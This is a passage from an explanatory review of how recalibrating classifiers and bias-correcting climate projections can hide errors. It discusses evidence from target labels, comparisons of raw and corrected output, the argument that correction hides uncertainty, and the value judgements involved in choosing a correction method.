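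The statistical evidence is weak. Virdee gives p-values only for the difference between the two methods in how well they rank cases. After adjustment for testing four conditions, all four are 0.9895, so chance could easily explain those differences. The Brier differences and slopes have no confidence intervals. Virdee also names neither the dataset nor the conditions, so a reader can't tell what kind of shift separates C1 from C4. The poor slopes of isotonic regression do fit its known weakness with small samples.

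Subgroup checks need labels for every group, and results for small groups are noisy. Testing many groups also produces false alarms. If someone tests 20 independent groups at the usual 5 percent level and none has a fault, the chance that at least one looks faulty is still 64 percent. The bigger limitation is that someone must think of the groups beforehand, unless they use a search like that of Kobalczyk and van der Schaar.

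### A few labels from the target

The most direct test is to collect some outcomes from the new setting. Even a small sample can expose a large failure, and in Afrin and Shihab's study 16 labels were a better warning sign than the accuracy gap. Detecting smaller errors takes more labels. Suppose a corrected classifier's average confidence in a new hospital is 0.8, but its accuracy is only 0.7. With 25 labelled cases, the measured accuracy has a standard error of 0.09, so the gap of 0.1 could easily be due to chance. The standard error falls to 0.05 with 100 labels and to 0.02 with 400.

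The labelled cases should be a random sample. If the hospital follows up only the patients the classifier flagged, it learns nothing about the others' outcomes.

For climate projections, the nearest equivalent is to compare simulated trends with observed ones. The IPCC considers this useful but limited at the regional scale. Natural variation over decades can hide a trend, the observations contain errors, and past trends may have different causes from future ones.

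### Comparing raw and corrected output

Keeping the uncorrected output takes almost no effort, and comparing it with the corrected output shows how much of a result comes from the correction. The difference is often large. Ehret and colleagues cite a study of 39 climate models in Australia's Murray–Darling basin, where correction changed the average annual rainfall by 18 percent and the spread among the models by 122 percent. In a German study of floods on the Ruhr, correcting rain and temperature changed the simulated monthly flood sizes by 23 to 181 percent of the observed values. A global study of river flows found regions where correction altered the projected change by more than the change itself.

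Spuler and colleagues compared raw and corrected rainfall for 2070–2100 over Sicily, using 25 global models and a high-emission scenario. Of the four correction methods, some widened the spread among the models and others narrowed it, by different amounts in different months. Analysts often read that spread as the uncertainty of the projection, so two analysts using different methods could reach different conclusions about how uncertain future rainfall is.

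Spuler and colleagues also tested whether correction keeps the physical explanation for the spread among models. Models disagree about future Mediterranean rain partly because they disagree about how much the tropics will warm. The team measured this link in 30 models before and after correction with seven methods. Depending on the method and the region, the link became stronger, became weaker or disappeared.

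None of these comparisons shows whether the raw or the corrected output is closer to the truth. A small difference isn't reassuring either. In the heat-stress study by Zscheischler and colleagues, correction mostly failed where the model's temperature bias was small.

### Does correction hide uncertainty from users?

Ehret and colleagues made the best-known case against correction. They argue that it narrows the range of simulations without a satisfactory physical reason, by bringing every model into agreement with observations, and that users mostly don't know this has happened. They conclude that correction "hides rather than reduces uncertainty". For example, suppose five models put today's average temperature in a valley at 8, 9, 10, 12 and 13 degrees, and the true value is 10. After correction, all five give 10. The models are no better than before, but users can no longer see the 5-degree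 disagreement that would have given them reason to doubt the models.

They use a thermometer to explain what a justified correction requires. If it always reads 3 degrees too low, adding 3 degrees is a sound correction. But if one knows only that it once read 3 degrees when the true temperature was 6, adding 3 and doubling the reading both fit that observation. At a reading of 10, the first correction gives 13 degrees and the second gives 20. Correcting a climate projection poses a similar problem, because the data come from one climate and the user wants to know about another.

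Hydrologists usually correct the simulated weather and then run a river model on it. They could instead run the river model on the raw weather and correct the river flow, which has the same statistical justification. Ehret and colleagues also doubt that hydrologists would accept this second method without knowing how much the correction changed the result. The comparison is not quite fair, because a river model can behave very differently with the wrong weather. If the raw simulation is too cold for snow to melt on time, remapping the flow will not correct the timing of the spring flood.

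*Quantile-based bias correction and uncertainty quantification of extreme event attribution statements* (2016) also warns that bias correction "can mask serious errors", here in estimates of how much human influence has changed the probability of an extreme event, such as a heatwave. Its method finds the simulated event that is as rare in the model's present climate as the real event was in the observations, then estimates how often the model produces such an event in a world without human influence. This gives the event the right rarity by construction, even if the model produces its heatwaves for the wrong reasons. The paper therefore cautions that bias correction can't replace physical insight into where the bias comes from. Where El Niño is involved, it suggests correcting an El Niño index instead of the variable itself.

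The main reply is that raw output can give useless answers, because many effects of climate depend on fixed thresholds. If a model runs 3 degrees too warm, a night of −1 degree becomes +2, and a crop model that uses it will simulate no frost damage in an orchard that freezes every spring. Spuler and colleagues note that most projects that run impact models on climate projections require corrected data. The IPCC chapter states with high confidence that bias adjustment has proven beneficial as an interface between climate projections and impact models in many contexts. It also says that many findings challenge the assumption of constant bias, so its endorsement of the method's usefulness doesn't settle whether errors remain in the corrected output.

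Ehret and colleagues accept that raw output is too biased for direct use in most impact studies, and that criticising correction does not make the biases go away. They ask that every impact study publish its results for both raw and corrected input, for the past and the future, with a detailed explanation of the method. For non-expert readers, they think it may be better not to publish the corrected results. The orchard example shows the difficulty with that last suggestion, since a non-expert would be left with a projection of no frost. Publishing both is easier to defend. It means running the impact model twice, but it shows a user how much the result depends on the correction.

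They also think correction can help diagnose model errors. The pattern of the bias across places and seasons can help modellers find the process their model gets wrong, if someone examines the bias before removing it.

### Value judgements in the choice of method

If several corrections fit the past equally well, the choice between them depends partly on what the user needs. Spuler and colleagues examine that choice using three criteria from research on climate services. Information should be credible (scientifically sound), salient (relevant and practical for its users) and legitimate (produced in a way that is fair to the people it affects). They concentrate on credibility and salience, and describe four approaches.

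| Approach | What it favours | What it costs |
|---|---|---|
| One method for every region and use | Ease of use and comparable results | Nobody checks whether the method suits the particular use |
| Choosing a method for each use after testing several | Accuracy for the question at hand | Time and expertise |
| Using several methods and treating their spread as uncertainty | A wider range of possible outcomes | More computation, and a spread that is hard to interpret |
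| No correction | Keeping the model's physics intact | Output that many impact models cannot use |

The single-method approach is the most common. A research group publishes a corrected dataset after a general evaluation, and hundreds of later studies may use it, usually without evaluating it again. Spuler and colleagues argue that a general evaluation can't guarantee good performance, because the best method depends on the variable, the region and the physical source of the bias. Using a shared method makes results comparable, but they don't accept comparability as evidence of scientific quality.

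Spuler and colleagues object to treating several methods as an ensemble, even though it looks cautious, because it combines methods with opposite assumptions, such as those that preserve trends and those that change them. Some of these assumptions are hard to defend for a given use, and keeping the methods that rely on them can make the range of results wider than it should be. One study they cite attributed up to 70 percent of the variance in some projections to the choice of correction and downscaling method, but part of that variance reflects methods that a closer look would have excluded.

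Some questions can be answered without correcting model output. A water utility could work out which combinations of warming and drying would empty its reservoir, then assess how plausible they are. This takes a lot of computation and is hard to extend to large areas. Other studies add the projected change to observed weather, which works less well when an impact model needs many variables with realistic relations between them.

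Spuler and colleagues conclude that none of the four approaches is both credible and salient for every use. They are most sympathetic to testing methods for each use, though they acknowledge that several methods may turn out equally defensible and that local users often lack the time and skills for it. The two lead authors have a stake in this approach because they developed ibicus, a software package for making such comparisons.

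Central banks use scenarios from a shared network to test how well their financial systems would withstand climate risks. The scenarios use one correction method worldwide because institutions such as the International Monetary Fund need to compare countries. Yet in one study of crop models, the choice of correction method caused up to twice as much variance as the choice of climate models. If the shared method distorts rainfall in some region, every bank's test contains the same distortion, and comparing the banks' results will not reveal it.
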